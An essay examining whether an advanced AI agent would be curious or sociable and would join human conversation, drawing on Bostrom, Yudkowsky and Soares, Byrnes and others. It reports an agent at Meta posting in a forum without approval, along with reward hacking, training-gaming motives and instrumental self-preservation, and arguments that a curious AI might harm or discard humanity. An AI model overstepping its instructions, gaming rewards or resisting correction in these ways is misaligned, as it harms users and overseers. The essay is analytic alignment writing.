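# What an advanced AI would want, and whether it would join human conversation

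## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program that takes actions as well as giving answers. It can search, run code, send messages, and choose its next step based on the results. What would motivate an advanced agent is a long-standing question in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm. Philosophers and computer scientists first approached it through argument, years before there were capable agents to observe. Such agents now exist, and many can reach places where people talk. This raises the practical question of whether an agent that is not built like a human would have reasons to join human discussion, especially online. The motives usually proposed are curiosity, sociability, and some mix of short-term and long-term rewards.

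In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent analysed it, then posted a reply in the thread without approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), only the engineer should have seen that reply. An employee acted on the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours Meta staff had access to company and user data they weren't authorised to see. A Meta spokesperson said the agent had done nothing beyond posting inaccurate advice, which a human could also have done.

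The Information first reported the story in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* (2026), using internal messages and an incident report. The word "rogue" appears in both headlines and in the machine-written summary of OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026). It is a guess about motive. The reports establish only that the agent had an instruction to analyse and none to post, that it was able to post, and that it did.

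Other agents with a similar freedom have behaved differently. Reed, Sugimura and Zangari (2025), in *AI Agents with Human-Like Collaborative Tools*, gave coding agents a journal and a small social feed, and invited them to post, browse or ignore the feed. The agents wrote two to nine times as often as they read. *Read and Ignore* (2026) gave ten language models public-service records to look through and no set task. They opened the records in 96.9% of runs, but 80.3% of runs were idle, and in about a third the agent said it needed an instruction. When given an explicit task, the agents produced a piece of work in 86% of runs but read the files in only half. So whether an agent reads, replies to or ignores a place depends at least partly on what someone has just asked it to do. The rest depends on the agent itself, and describing that requires some vocabulary.

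### Goals, rewards and drives

A motivation is whatever in an agent makes it favour actions it expects to lead to a given result. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) use the word in this minimal sense in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, and one of their examples is a tendency to put a closing bracket after an opening one. Saying that an AI has a motivation does not imply that it has feelings, or that some identifiable part of it is a wish.

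If an agent with an account on a public bicycle repair forum pursues the repair of bicycles for its own sake, that is a terminal goal (philosophers also say "final goal"). Reading old threads, posting advice and staying on good terms with the moderators would be instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help get bicycles repaired.

Posting can certainly be a useful instrumental goal. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let teams of ten agents share a forum while they worked on problems that a program could score. On a network-classification problem, a team averaged 79.0, against 69.1 for the best of ten agents working alone, and eight of the twelve problems showed the same pattern. The prompt asked the agents to share their results, so the experiment shows that posting can help agents raise a score, but not whether they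 would have posted without being asked.

Goals can come from reinforcement learning, which is training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward. The rule that sets the reward is called the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write it as a function that assigns a number to every combination of a situation and an action. Suppose the designer of the bicycle agent gives it a reward of 1 when the person who asked marks its reply as the solution, and subtracts 0.1 for every post to discourage spam. If a reply has probability $p$ of being marked as the solution, the average reward for posting it is $p - 0.1$. A well-trained agent will post only when it estimates that a reply has more than a 10% chance of being marked as the solution.

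Suppose the agent also receives a reward of 0.2 whenever somebody answers one of its posts. This added reward is a drive, a part of the reward function that makes some things attractive or aversive from the start. If a post has probability $q$ of drawing an answer, its expected reward is $p + 0.2q - 0.1$. Once $q$ passes one half, posting has a positive expected reward even when $p$ is zero, so the agent has a reason to write useless posts that people are likely to answer.

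The designer might instead add a bonus of 0.05 whenever a thread turns out differently from what the agent predicted. This bonus is an intrinsic reward, which means it rewards something about the agent's own learning or control, such as surprise, rather than success at the task. An agent can collect it by reading, without posting. The everyday name for this is curiosity, which can mean seeking information, being rewarded for seeking it, or valuing discovery for its own sake. Designers also use empowerment as an intrinsic reward. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later observe. An agent that plans ahead also needs a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay.

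What the agent ends up pursuing can still differ from its reward function. Mallen and Shlegeris treat reinforcement learning as a process of selection, in which patterns inside the network gain influence if the behaviour they cause earns reward. Several motivations can lead to behaviour that earns reward equally well. As long as people accept only advice that works, three different agents would earn much the same reward: one that wants bicycles repaired, one that wants its replies marked as solutions, and one that behaves well in training because it wants to be put to use later, when it can pursue some purpose of its own. Their behaviour would differ when a confused owner would gladly accept a flattering wrong answer, or when training ends.

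### Intelligence and goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any terminal goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. His example is an AI whose only terminal goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. The planning ability needed to cure a disease would be just as useful for counting sand. If he is right, intelligence alone does not guarantee that an agent will develop sensible goals or an interest in other minds.

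David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire supports the thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override them, or be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. He answers the moral objection similarly. Even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them must care about them, an agent might plan superbly and yet lack the faculty for grasping them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could be excellent at arranging his life around this preference.

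The reply depends on the narrow meaning of "intelligence". A critic who believes that anyone with a superhuman understanding of the world would also grasp its moral facts will not accept the separation. But the narrow meaning is the relevant one for predicting what a system would do, because an agent that is good at getting what it wants is powerful whatever else it fails to understand. The thesis is about what is possible, not which goals real training tends to produce or how easily anyone could install a chosen goal.

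Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that very different terminal goals lead to the same instrumental goals. An AI that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi will calculate more of them if it keeps running, gets more computers, improves its methods, and keeps the same goal. It therefore has reasons to protect itself and to acquire resources and knowledge, and so does the AI that counts sand, even if neither values survival for its own sake.

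Stephen Omohundro, who wrote pioneering papers on the subject in 2008, called such tendencies "drives". Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests a felt urge. He points out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

The convergence also depends on circumstances. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little need for its own knowledge, and where knowledge takes a lot of resources to acquire, an agent may prefer to have less of it. Even where the reasons apply, the thesis does not let us predict an agent's particular actions. It gives grounds to expect that many agents would want useful information, but that is not enough to expect them to ask people for it.

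### Three kinds of system

Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent would want, based on what its designers built into it, the human template from which it inherited its motives, or, when nothing else is known, instrumental convergence. Today's discussions conflate three kinds of system, and these methods are more useful for some than for others.

Language models, such as those behind chatbots, come closest to inheritance, although Bostrom had in mind a detailed copy of a human brain. Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict how text continues, using an enormous quantity of text written mostly by people. Predicting well requires more than word statistics. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue correctly only if it has picked up multiplication.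 To continue a text by an angry customer or a patient teacher, the model likewise has to pick up how such a person would continue. In this way it acquires personas, which are characters with stable traits and apparent motives. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, then shapes how the model behaves in use. On one account, which *From personas to intentions* takes as a good first approximation, post-training selects and refines a persona the model already acquired in pretraining. A language-model agent, like the one at Meta, is such a model run in a loop with tools and memory.

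A reinforcement learner with a hand-written reward function has no such ancestry. The designer's intention can mislead badly, even though it ought to be the best guide to what the system will do. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners that scored highly by crashing round in circles and never finished the course. A system without human ancestry can still behave in familiar ways. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained agents to find food and survive in a simulated world. The agents developed orderly exploration, a memory for food patches and a form of planning, much as foraging insects and rodents do. They had not been shown how insects behave, and developed similar habits because they faced similar problems.

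The remaining kind is the hypothetical superintelligence of unknown design, the subject of Bostrom's paper. Because there is nothing to observe, claims about what it would want have to rest mostly on arguments such as instrumental convergence.

A non-human-structured agent is one whose motivational system was neither copied from the human brain nor learned by imitating people. The hand-rewarded learner qualifies because its reward function, though written by a person, does not contain that person's motives. A language model does not qualify, whatever its hardware, because it learns by imitating people. The hypothetical superintelligence might or might not qualify. If it is developed from language models, its motives may keep some human influence, though that influence may fade. Mallen and Shlegeris judge that pretraining still substantially influences how current models behave after reinforcement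 learning, and expect imitation to matter less as developers optimise behaviour harder. An experiment on a chatbot is therefore weak evidence about a mind that never learned from people.

### Inferring a motive from behaviour

Suppose the bicycle agent replies in every thread. The obvious reading is that it wants to reply. Armstrong and Mindermann show formally how little the behaviour supports this. They divide an agent into a reward function $R$, which stands for what it wants, and a planner $p$, which stands for however it turns wants into conduct. An observer sees only the resulting policy $\pi$, the agent's rule for what to do in each situation, and any pair with $p(R) = \pi$ fits the observations perfectly. At least these three do:

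- The agent gets reward for replying, and its planner picks whatever is most rewarding.
- The agent wants nothing at all, and its planner produces replies regardless.
- The agent loathes replying, and its planner unfailingly picks the worst option.

Watching for longer does not help, because the observer in the argument already knows the complete policy. Surprisingly, a preference for simple explanations does not help either. Absurd pairs like these are among the simplest available, and reversing the sign of both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description. This result assumes that the length is measured in a "reasonable" programming language, a term with no agreed definition. An assumption from outside the data does help, for instance that the agent is moderately good at getting what it wants. People make that assumption about each other all the time. The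 paper is about inferring human preferences, but this part of the argument does not depend on the agent being human.

Even if we assume the agent was roughly competent, the Meta case still has several possible explanations. The agent may have taken "analyse this question" to include answering it. It may have had some motivation to help the colleague. Or it may have been continuing a familiar pattern, since forum questions are very often followed by replies in the text that language models learn from. These explanations predict different things. If the agent misread its instructions, telling it plainly that the analysis is only for the engineer should stop it from posting. If it was trying to help the colleague, it should have less reason to post in a thread that already has a good answer, but if it was only continuing a pattern, it might still post there.

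Arguments like Bostrom's cannot show which of such explanations is correct, because an existing system's goal has to be determined empirically. These arguments start from an assumed goal and show what an agent with that goal would have reason to do. They can also expose hidden assumptions, such as the idea that intelligence brings benevolence.

Experiments can reveal more because they can change one thing at a time. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to improve an email seeking investment for a firm. The firm's documents included a legal review showing that its main client used the product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model blew the whistle in 65% of runs, for example by adding the concern to the email. It never did so when the surveillance material was replaced with harmless content. Removing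 only the ethically charged content lowered the rate from 65% to 35%, by far the largest effect of any single change, so ethical concern looks like the main motive.

Disclosure also varied with who would receive the email. The model disclosed in 88% of runs when the recipient was the company's board, 23% when it was a regulator and 11% when it was landlords. These rates followed the recipient's financial stake more closely than its power to stop the abuse. The model's stated reasons were also a poor guide to its behavior, since ethics had the largest effect but was not the reason it cited most often.

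Such results depend on knowing what each change did, and an edit that removes the ethics may remove other things too. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, add that test settings are easily contrived in ways that mislead. There are also no known correct answers to check results against, so *Model Incrimination*, a paper from the same line of work, relies on agreement among independent experiments as its standard of proof. Researchers can also look for evidence inside the network, but *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds problems with measures of goal-directedness that rely on a network's internal activity, as well as with those that rely on behaviour.

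Field observation of AI agents can show what they do among real people, and how often. Experiments leave the frequency of worrying behaviour in ordinary use unclear because, as the UK AI Security Institute notes, researchers find it by deliberately searching for it. But field observation lacks controls. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares recent work on deceptive AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers collected striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Then Herbert Terrace went through hours of video of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without knowing it.

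On a forum, an agent's owner may have prompted it to post every hour or to sound lonely, but other users see only the posts. Without seeing the owner's instructions, they cannot tell that agent from one that returned for its own reasons.

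## Arguments about whether an advanced AI would be curious

If Bostrom is right about instrumental convergence, an agent with almost any goal has some reason to acquire useful knowledge. People who seek knowledge are often curious, which suggests that an advanced AI would be curious too. In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of very capable AI, argued that this does not follow. He thinks people confuse three senses of curiosity: the behaviour of investigating surprises, the drive that rewards it, and valuing discovery for its own sake. An AI that achieves difficult things will probably need the behaviour, but it could have that without having the drive or caring about discovery at all.

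Soares makes the same point about survival. An AI that works out that it can't fetch the coffee if a truck hits it will avoid trucks, even if it has no fear of death. He claims only that there is more than one way to get the behaviour, not that an AI will have nothing like a human drive.

### The value of information

Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky develop the argument in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say a mind could seek out information without enjoying discovery. It could estimate how much a piece of information would help it, a quantity known as the value of information, and investigate whenever that benefit outweighs the time and resources required.

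Suppose an agent has to choose an action $a$ whose payoff $U$ depends on facts it is unsure of, and it could make an observation $o$ first. Then

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid o]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

The first term is the payoff the agent expects if it looks and then picks the best action given what it saw. The second is the payoff it expects from the best action it could pick now, without looking.

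For example, the agent that gives advice on bicycle repair might hear from three owners of the same model that a creak came back after the usual fix, and put the chance of a faulty part at 10%. Recommending the usual fix is worth 10 if the part is sound and 0 if it is faulty. Recommending a replacement is worth 10 if the part is faulty and 4 if it is sound, because the owner then buys a part they don't need. Without more information, the usual fix has an expected payoff of 9 and the replacement 4.6, so the agent would recommend the usual fix. If it could find out for certain whether the part is faulty by checking the manufacturer's recall notices, it would give the right advice either way and get 10. The information is therefore worth 10 − 9 = 1, and checking is worthwhile if it lowers the payoff by less than that.

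At a 50% chance of a fault, the value of checking rises to 3. If the agent expects fifty more owners to ask the same question, one check is worth about fifty times as much as it is for a single owner. But if the usual fix were the best advice whether or not the part was faulty, the value of checking would be zero, no matter how puzzling the creak was.

A curious person might investigate a creak even without a practical reason to. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines the value of information, for an agent that learns over a long period, as how much the information gathered so far raises an ideal learner's expected reward. By this measure, watching television can supply plenty of worthless information, while searching an empty part of a maze has some value because it leaves less of the maze to search.

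One objection is that the most valuable discoveries are often those whose benefits nobody could have estimated. For example, someone might dig up an odd patch of dirt for no particular reason and find treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that evolution shaped people's sense of which oddities deserve attention. A strange squawk from the bathroom makes us very curious, a discoloured patch of ground makes us slightly curious, and a hand that is still attached to its wrist doesn't make us curious at all. An agent could learn similar rules from records of past discoveries. If one in 200 oddities of a certain type turned out to matter, and each of those was worth 500, then investigating one is worth 2.5 on average, even if the agent has no idea what it will find.

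An advanced AI might also learn better rules than ours for deciding what to investigate. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people were long satisfied with the explanation that Thor threw lightning bolts, and that the far more useful mathematics of lightning often bores students.

This answers the objection in principle, but the calculation can be very hard. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) studies the narrower problem of measuring how much an observation teaches an agent about its world, using only the agent's prediction errors. The paper proves that none of the candidate measures it considers can recover the true amount in general from a finite run of experience, though the problem becomes tractable in some restricted settings. A real agent would therefore need shortcuts. A rule such as "look into anything surprising if it takes little effort" would look like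 a drive from the outside. Yudkowsky and Soares consider explicit calculation the most likely method for a superintelligence, but they don't think every AI will use it, and they expect some to investigate in ways that resemble neither calculation nor human curiosity.

### Whether an agent would add the drive, or keep it

An agent that already investigates whatever is worth investigating gains nothing by making investigation pleasant. Yudkowsky and Soares compare adding this pleasure to taking a drug that makes you delighted whenever you open a car door. You already open the door when you need to drive somewhere, so the drug wouldn't make you any better at buying groceries, and you might end up opening and closing the door instead of going to the shop.

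Describing how enjoyable curiosity is might not persuade an AI to become curious. In one thought experiment, an AI wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It could correctly predict that, if it changed itself to pursue happiness, its future self would be glad of the change but would make fewer cubes. It declines because it judges the change by its present goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI with a curiosity drive might replace it with something more efficient, since a drive can waste effort on useless puzzles. This part of their argument is weaker because it depends on what the agent values. If exploring once earned the agent reward but it now wants titanium cubes, the drive diverts effort from making them, and the agent has a reason to remove it. If the agent has come to value discovery for its own sake, removing that value would mean abandoning one of its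 own goals, which it has the same reason to avoid as the cube-maker has to avoid giving up cubes. Yudkowsky and Soares make an exception for AIs that prefer to keep their drives. Their argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that an agent without curiosity would acquire it, but much less reason to expect that a curious agent would lose it.

### Exploring without boredom

Boredom is useful to people because it stops them from doing the same thing forever when something better might be available. An agent can get this benefit by weighing exploration (trying options it knows little about) against exploitation (using the best option it has found).

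Suppose one lever pays 5 every time. An untried lever pays either 10 every time, with probability 0.2, or nothing ever. With $n$ pulls left, staying with the known lever earns $5n$. If the agent tries the new lever once and then uses whichever is better, it expects

$$0.2 \times 10n + 0.8 \times 5(n-1) = 6n - 4$$

This is more than $5n$ when $n$ is greater than 4. So an agent with a hundred pulls left should try the new lever, even though it will probably pay nothing, but an agent with three left should keep pulling the old one. If the new lever turns out to pay nothing, the agent goes back to the old one and pulls it until the end.

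An ideal learner may choose to remain ignorant. Lidayan and colleagues describe a caterpillar that hatches on a weed where eating earns a reward of 21. There is a 10% chance that a nearby bush is better, and crawling over to check carries a penalty of 5. A caterpillar that gives enough weight to future reward will check, because it can come back, but one that cares mostly about immediate reward will stay and never learn whether the bush is better. Both behave optimally given their discount factors.

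Yudkowsky and Soares give the extreme example of a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every plausible recipe, which would look like a love of novelty. But it would stop experimenting once further improvements became negligible, because it would have nothing useful left to learn. Though it would know that a human would find this boring, it would happily turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake and eat that until the end of time.

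### Why a learner might need the drive

The arguments above describe an agent that already knows enough to estimate the value of an observation. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modelled on the brain, argues in the *Two subsystems* chapter of his *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised 2026) that an AI needs a curiosity drive early in training and can probably do without it later. A capable AI that is trying to invent a better solar cell will look for surprises because experience has taught it that this helps. But at the start of training it knows nothing about solar cells, the world or itself, so it can't make such estimates and the reward function has to push it towards learning.

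People also seek information without being curious about it. Byrnes gives the example of someone who reads an extremely boring book because it will help with a project, even though they are more curious about everything else.

Some common learning methods have a similar limitation. Lidayan and colleagues note that widely used reinforcement learning algorithms take no account of the value of information, and they explain curiosity bonuses as a correction for this. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the reward at time $t$ as

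$$r_t = r^e_t + \eta_t\, r^i_t$$

where $r^e$ is the reward for the task, $r^i$ is the curiosity bonus and $\eta_t$ sets how much the bonus counts. Designers can shrink $\eta_t$ as training goes on. If they leave the bonus in place, it can pull the agent away from the best way of doing the task.

Shrinking $\eta_t$ to zero ends the reward for exploring, but it doesn't necessarily remove a taste for exploring that the agent has already acquired. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop instincts and desires related to gathering information, though they doubt these would look much like human curiosity. Lidayan and colleagues offer a partial remedy by proving that bonuses of a certain mathematical form can guide exploration without making it optimal for the agent to pursue the bonus at the expense of the task.

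Byrnes considers a leftover curiosity drive dangerous. If an AI found him in a burning house, he wouldn't want it to be torn between saving him and learning how people behave when they are on fire.

Jacob Cannell, who has debated the question with Byrnes online, gives curiosity a larger role. He groups it with empowerment, the agent's influence over what it will later observe, and considers both nearly necessary for any generally capable AI. His main reason is that rewards in the real world are sparse, unlike those in a video game that awards points every few seconds. If success takes twenty correct moves in a row, with four options each time, an agent that acts at random succeeds about once in a trillion attempts, and until then it gets no reward to learn from. Learning about the world and gaining control over it are useful for nearly every long-term goal, so rewarding them gives the agent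 something to work on in the meantime. Cannell thinks this also explains why children play and why people learn the value of money so quickly.

Cannell and Byrnes agree more than they first appear to. Cannell says that an agent driven only by curiosity and empowerment would be completely unsafe, and that designers should use these drives to get learning started, not as the final goal. Byrnes doubts that empowerment needs its own reward, because a curious agent can work out that influence is useful. Both have in mind an AI that learns largely from its own experience, under a reward function that someone has written.

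In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, the writer Gwern Branwen questions whether an advanced AI would be curious. He argues that curiosity emerges only when the environment contains surprises worth learning about and the agent can remember what it finds, use it, and live long enough for the effort to be worthwhile. Plants meet few of these conditions and are never curious. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's skills into its brain, but a robot cat could receive a trained network.

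Copying also changes how a population can explore. In a method called posterior sampling, each copy draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it is, and acts as though it were true. If the shared model gives a theory a 10% chance, about ten copies in a hundred will act on it. Some succeed, others fail badly, and the shared model learns from all of them. The population explores very well, although each copy behaves like a closed-minded fanatic. Gwern adds that AI can learn from simulations and from the record of what people have tried, including videos of reckless stunts.

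Gwern's argument suits language models better than Byrnes's or Cannell's does, because a pretrained model doesn't start from nothing when it first receives a reward. It may also have picked up a curious manner from the people who wrote its training text, which is a different route to curiosity from any of these. The case for an early curiosity drive remains strong for a system that learns from scratch by reward. Even a large fleet with access to all human records will eventually reach questions that nobody has investigated, and some member will have to run the experiment. That member has to behave curiously, but Gwern's argument doesn't require it to have a curiosity drive.

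Byrnes argues that curiosity alone doesn't direct an AI's attention toward people. An agent could spend eternity finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds, or in Rule 110, a very simple program that generates endlessly complex patterns, and ignore humans. He suspects that designers would need to add a drive to attend to human language and activity, at least early on.

### Whether a curious AI would keep people around

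Some people hope that curiosity would make a superintelligence safe. In April 2023 Elon Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that he planned to build an AI that "tries to understand the nature of the universe" (Fortune, 2023). When he launched his company xAI that July, he called a "maximally curious and truth-seeking" AI the safest kind to build, according to a later Fortune report (2023). He reasoned that humanity is much more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He also wanted to avoid programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to choose whose.

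Musk gave a fuller version of this argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He expects that humans will not control an AI vastly more intelligent than they are, so its values will have to protect them. He argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe would want to see where humanity goes. Eliminating people would free up material for only slightly more robots and would destroy all the information associated with humanity. He observed that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have set aside protected areas for them. He presented all this as a matter of probabilities.

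The best part of the case for a curious AI preserving humanity is that it would give up very little by doing so. If people use one billionth of the resources available to the AI, keeping them reduces what else it could discover by roughly a billionth, so they don't have to be the most interesting thing in the universe to be worth keeping. Extinction is also irreversible, so an agent that might later think of new questions about humanity has a reason to wait.

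Scott Alexander, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), sympathises with the aim of xAI's plan to make AI curious, but thinks the plan would be bad for people even if it worked. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and this rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human flourishing, and assign half of humanity to each as an experiment. It might also lose interest in humans after studying them for a thousand years, and find intelligent lizard-people more interesting. Scientists have built colonies of happy rats to see what would happen, then moved on to other experiments once they found out.

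Researchers have formally modeled purely curious agents. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which need no outside reward. In one version, the agent's utility is its information gain, the amount by which an observation reduces its uncertainty about how the world works. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that such agents don't have to balance exploration against exploitation, because exploration is their only goal.

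Alexander worries that an AI curious about complexity would replace people with random noise, which is more complex than people by some definitions. An agent rewarded for seeing unpredictable things would have this problem, and researchers have already seen trained agents get stuck watching a "noisy TV". An agent rewarded for information gain would avoid it, since it can't learn anything about the world from pure noise. But information gain makes the problem of fading interest worse. An agent that begins with 1,024 equally likely theories of human nature has 10 bits of uncertainty, and ten perfectly chosen yes-or-no observations will remove all of it. A real agent would have far more to learn, but *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) explains that an agent with finite initial uncertainty has only a finite amount of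 information to gain. To keep its interest, people would have to go on producing facts that it valued in themselves, even after it understood how people work.

Cohen and colleagues also show that very thorough exploration can be dangerous. They consider an agent guaranteed to eventually act optimally in every computable environment. They prove that if such an agent is in an environment where it can't get near-perfect reward forever, then for any event, it will either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. The paper applies this to the agent's own destruction, but the theorem also covers the destruction of something people care about. No practical AI has such a guarantee, so the theorem doesn't predict what one would do, but it does undermine the idea that more curiosity always makes an agent safer.

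Soares argues that even if an AI stayed interested in people, keeping them around would not be the most effective way to satisfy its curiosity. Alexander suggests it could dissect a few thousand people, learn the general principles and run simulations. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI could build minds more fascinating than ours from the same matter and energy. If it cared about its history, it might only keep a digital file of how our atoms were arranged. Musk's point that preserving humanity would take few resources is weaker against this objection. It gives the AI a reason to preserve something of humanity, but a record would take even fewer resources, and the argument gives no reason to prefer free and happy people to people in tanks.

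The comparison with rocks has a similar weakness. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, points out that an AI trying to maximise interest would compare humanity with everything it could make instead. Musk said on the podcast that extra robots would be identical, but Mowshowitz asks why the AI wouldn't make them different. He also separates understanding the universe from watching interesting things happen in it. If the goal is understanding, it is easiest to work out where humanity will go if it goes nowhere.

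Giving an AI the intended kind of curiosity is also a problem. Alexander imagines rewarding an AI for curious behaviour until it uncovers lost Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons. The AI may have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, and might eventually empty the solar system so that nothing was left to be uncertain about. *Maximal curiousity is not useful* similarly objects that people care much more about some truths than others, and usually prefer gossip to the number of valence electrons in carbon. Specifying which truths an AI should find interesting is therefore about as hard as specifying which outcomes it should find good, the problem that making an AI curious was supposed to avoid. Even getting it right might not help, since people are often more curious about conflict than harmony.

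Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could tell it to be maximally curious, and tell it to stop if it started dissecting people. An AI built to be curious above all else would have no reason to stop when told. Musk's reply to the general worry is that trying to give an AI good values is better than not trying, but this is no reason to choose curiosity over other values.

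Even if Musk is right that a curious AI would keep people around, it might not talk to them. If it wanted to see how society develops on its own, it would have a reason to stay out of the conversation, because joining in would change that development.

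## Arguments about whether it would be sociable

Curiosity alone gives an agent no particular reason to be more interested in people than in clouds. Most people don't need a reason, because they like looking at faces, enjoy company and get upset when someone they know is hurt. We call all of this sociability, but it is three separate things: paying attention to others, wanting their company or approval, and caring what happens to them.

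An agent could have any one of these without the other two. Suppose someone writes on the bicycle forum that her brakes feel soft and that she hopes to ride in the mountains on Saturday. An agent that only attends to people will read her post closely, along with her older ones, because her habits help it predict which part has worn out. An agent that only wants approval will notice that she wants to hear the brakes are fine, and may tell her so. An agent that only cares how riders fare will tell her not to ride, even if she resents it. It might also decide that it could prevent more crashes by writing to the manufacturer, and never post on the forum.

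Only an agent that wants company or approval gets what it wants from conversation itself. Other agents talk to get information or prevent a crash, and would stop if they found a better way to do so.

### Where social drives come from

*Two subsystems* divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, and Byrnes bases his account of social motives on this division. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the human brain. It starts with random settings, so its output is useless to the baby at first, but it improves with experience. The steering subsystem consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome specifies what it does. It runs some reactions itself, such as goosebumps, and sends rewards to the learning subsystem. Squirrels and people have roughly similar learning algorithms, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards it for burying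 nuts.

The steering subsystem can't use what the learning subsystem has learned. It has no representation of popularity, so the genome can't attach a reward directly to being popular. The steering subsystem has to rely on crude signals instead. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes mentions evidence that part of the human brainstem detects three dark blobs in a rough triangle, a pattern that faces happen to match.

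A social motive could then develop in steps. The blobs trigger a reaction that turns the baby towards a face. This gives the learning subsystem many faces to learn from, and it gradually forms concepts of particular people. Because the crude detector and the new concepts tend to be active at the same time, the brain can connect its built-in reactions to the concepts. Cannell calls this last step "correlation-guided proxy matching", and Byrnes thinks the idea is broadly right. The child eventually wants things that genes don't specify, such as an invitation to a party.

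Programmers would write the reward function of an AI built this way, so they would decide which drives it has. Byrnes sorts the possible drives into three categories.

| Category | Examples | Do people have them? | Would a future AI have them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, and perhaps attention to people, language and technology | Yes | Yes |
| All other human drives | Social instincts behind love, guilt, loyalty and fairness, as well as hunger, disgust and awe | Usually | Only if someone works out how they operate and developers add them |
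| Found in no animal | Increasing a bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | No | Yes, by default |

Byrnes tentatively lists attention to people among the necessary drives. His evidence is that newborns seem to have a brainstem mechanism that forces their attention onto faces (Morton and Johnson, 1991) and speech (Reynolds, 2026). This suggests that human brains use such a drive, but not that every learner needs one. Cannell objects that babies hear so much speech that any capable learner would pick it up, and that an innate detector could at most speed up the process.

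Language models partly support Cannell's view, since they learned language without a drive to attend to it. But their developers trained them on human text, and that choice of data replaced the drive that babies have. A robot that explored a forest alone would have neither the drive nor the human text. Byrnes thinks the drive would be easy to add, though, because it needs little more than a program that recognises human speech.

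He is much more confident that intelligence does not require social instincts. He has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths very well, and says they understood science, language and themselves, and carried out elaborate plans. He adds that people with autism, people with schizophrenia and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala, all have general intelligence, although their social drives differ greatly.

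Byrnes's evidence is weaker than his confidence suggests. Much of it comes from personal acquaintance, and he notes that the sociopaths had some social instincts, since they were more interested in manipulating people than toys. They also grew up among people with ordinary instincts, who taught them to speak and read. The examples show that a person can be highly intelligent without the usual concern for others, but not that a mind could become intelligent with no social drives at all.

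But the weaker conclusion is enough for Byrnes's main point, which is about ethics. If someone told you to put pebbles in your ears because your ears should have pebbles in them, no amount of argument would move you unless it appealed to something you already found motivating. Byrnes thinks that in most people, moral arguments eventually appeal to social instincts. A sociopath can correctly answer quiz questions about honour without feeling any pull towards being honourable.

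Byrnes expects developers of brain-like AI to include the drives that make it capable, add a convenient one such as increasing a bank balance, and leave out the social instincts because nobody knows how to program them. Such an AI would understand people very well but have no built-in desire for their company or concern for their welfare. This prediction doesn't apply to language models, which can acquire social traits from human text.

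### Approval Reward

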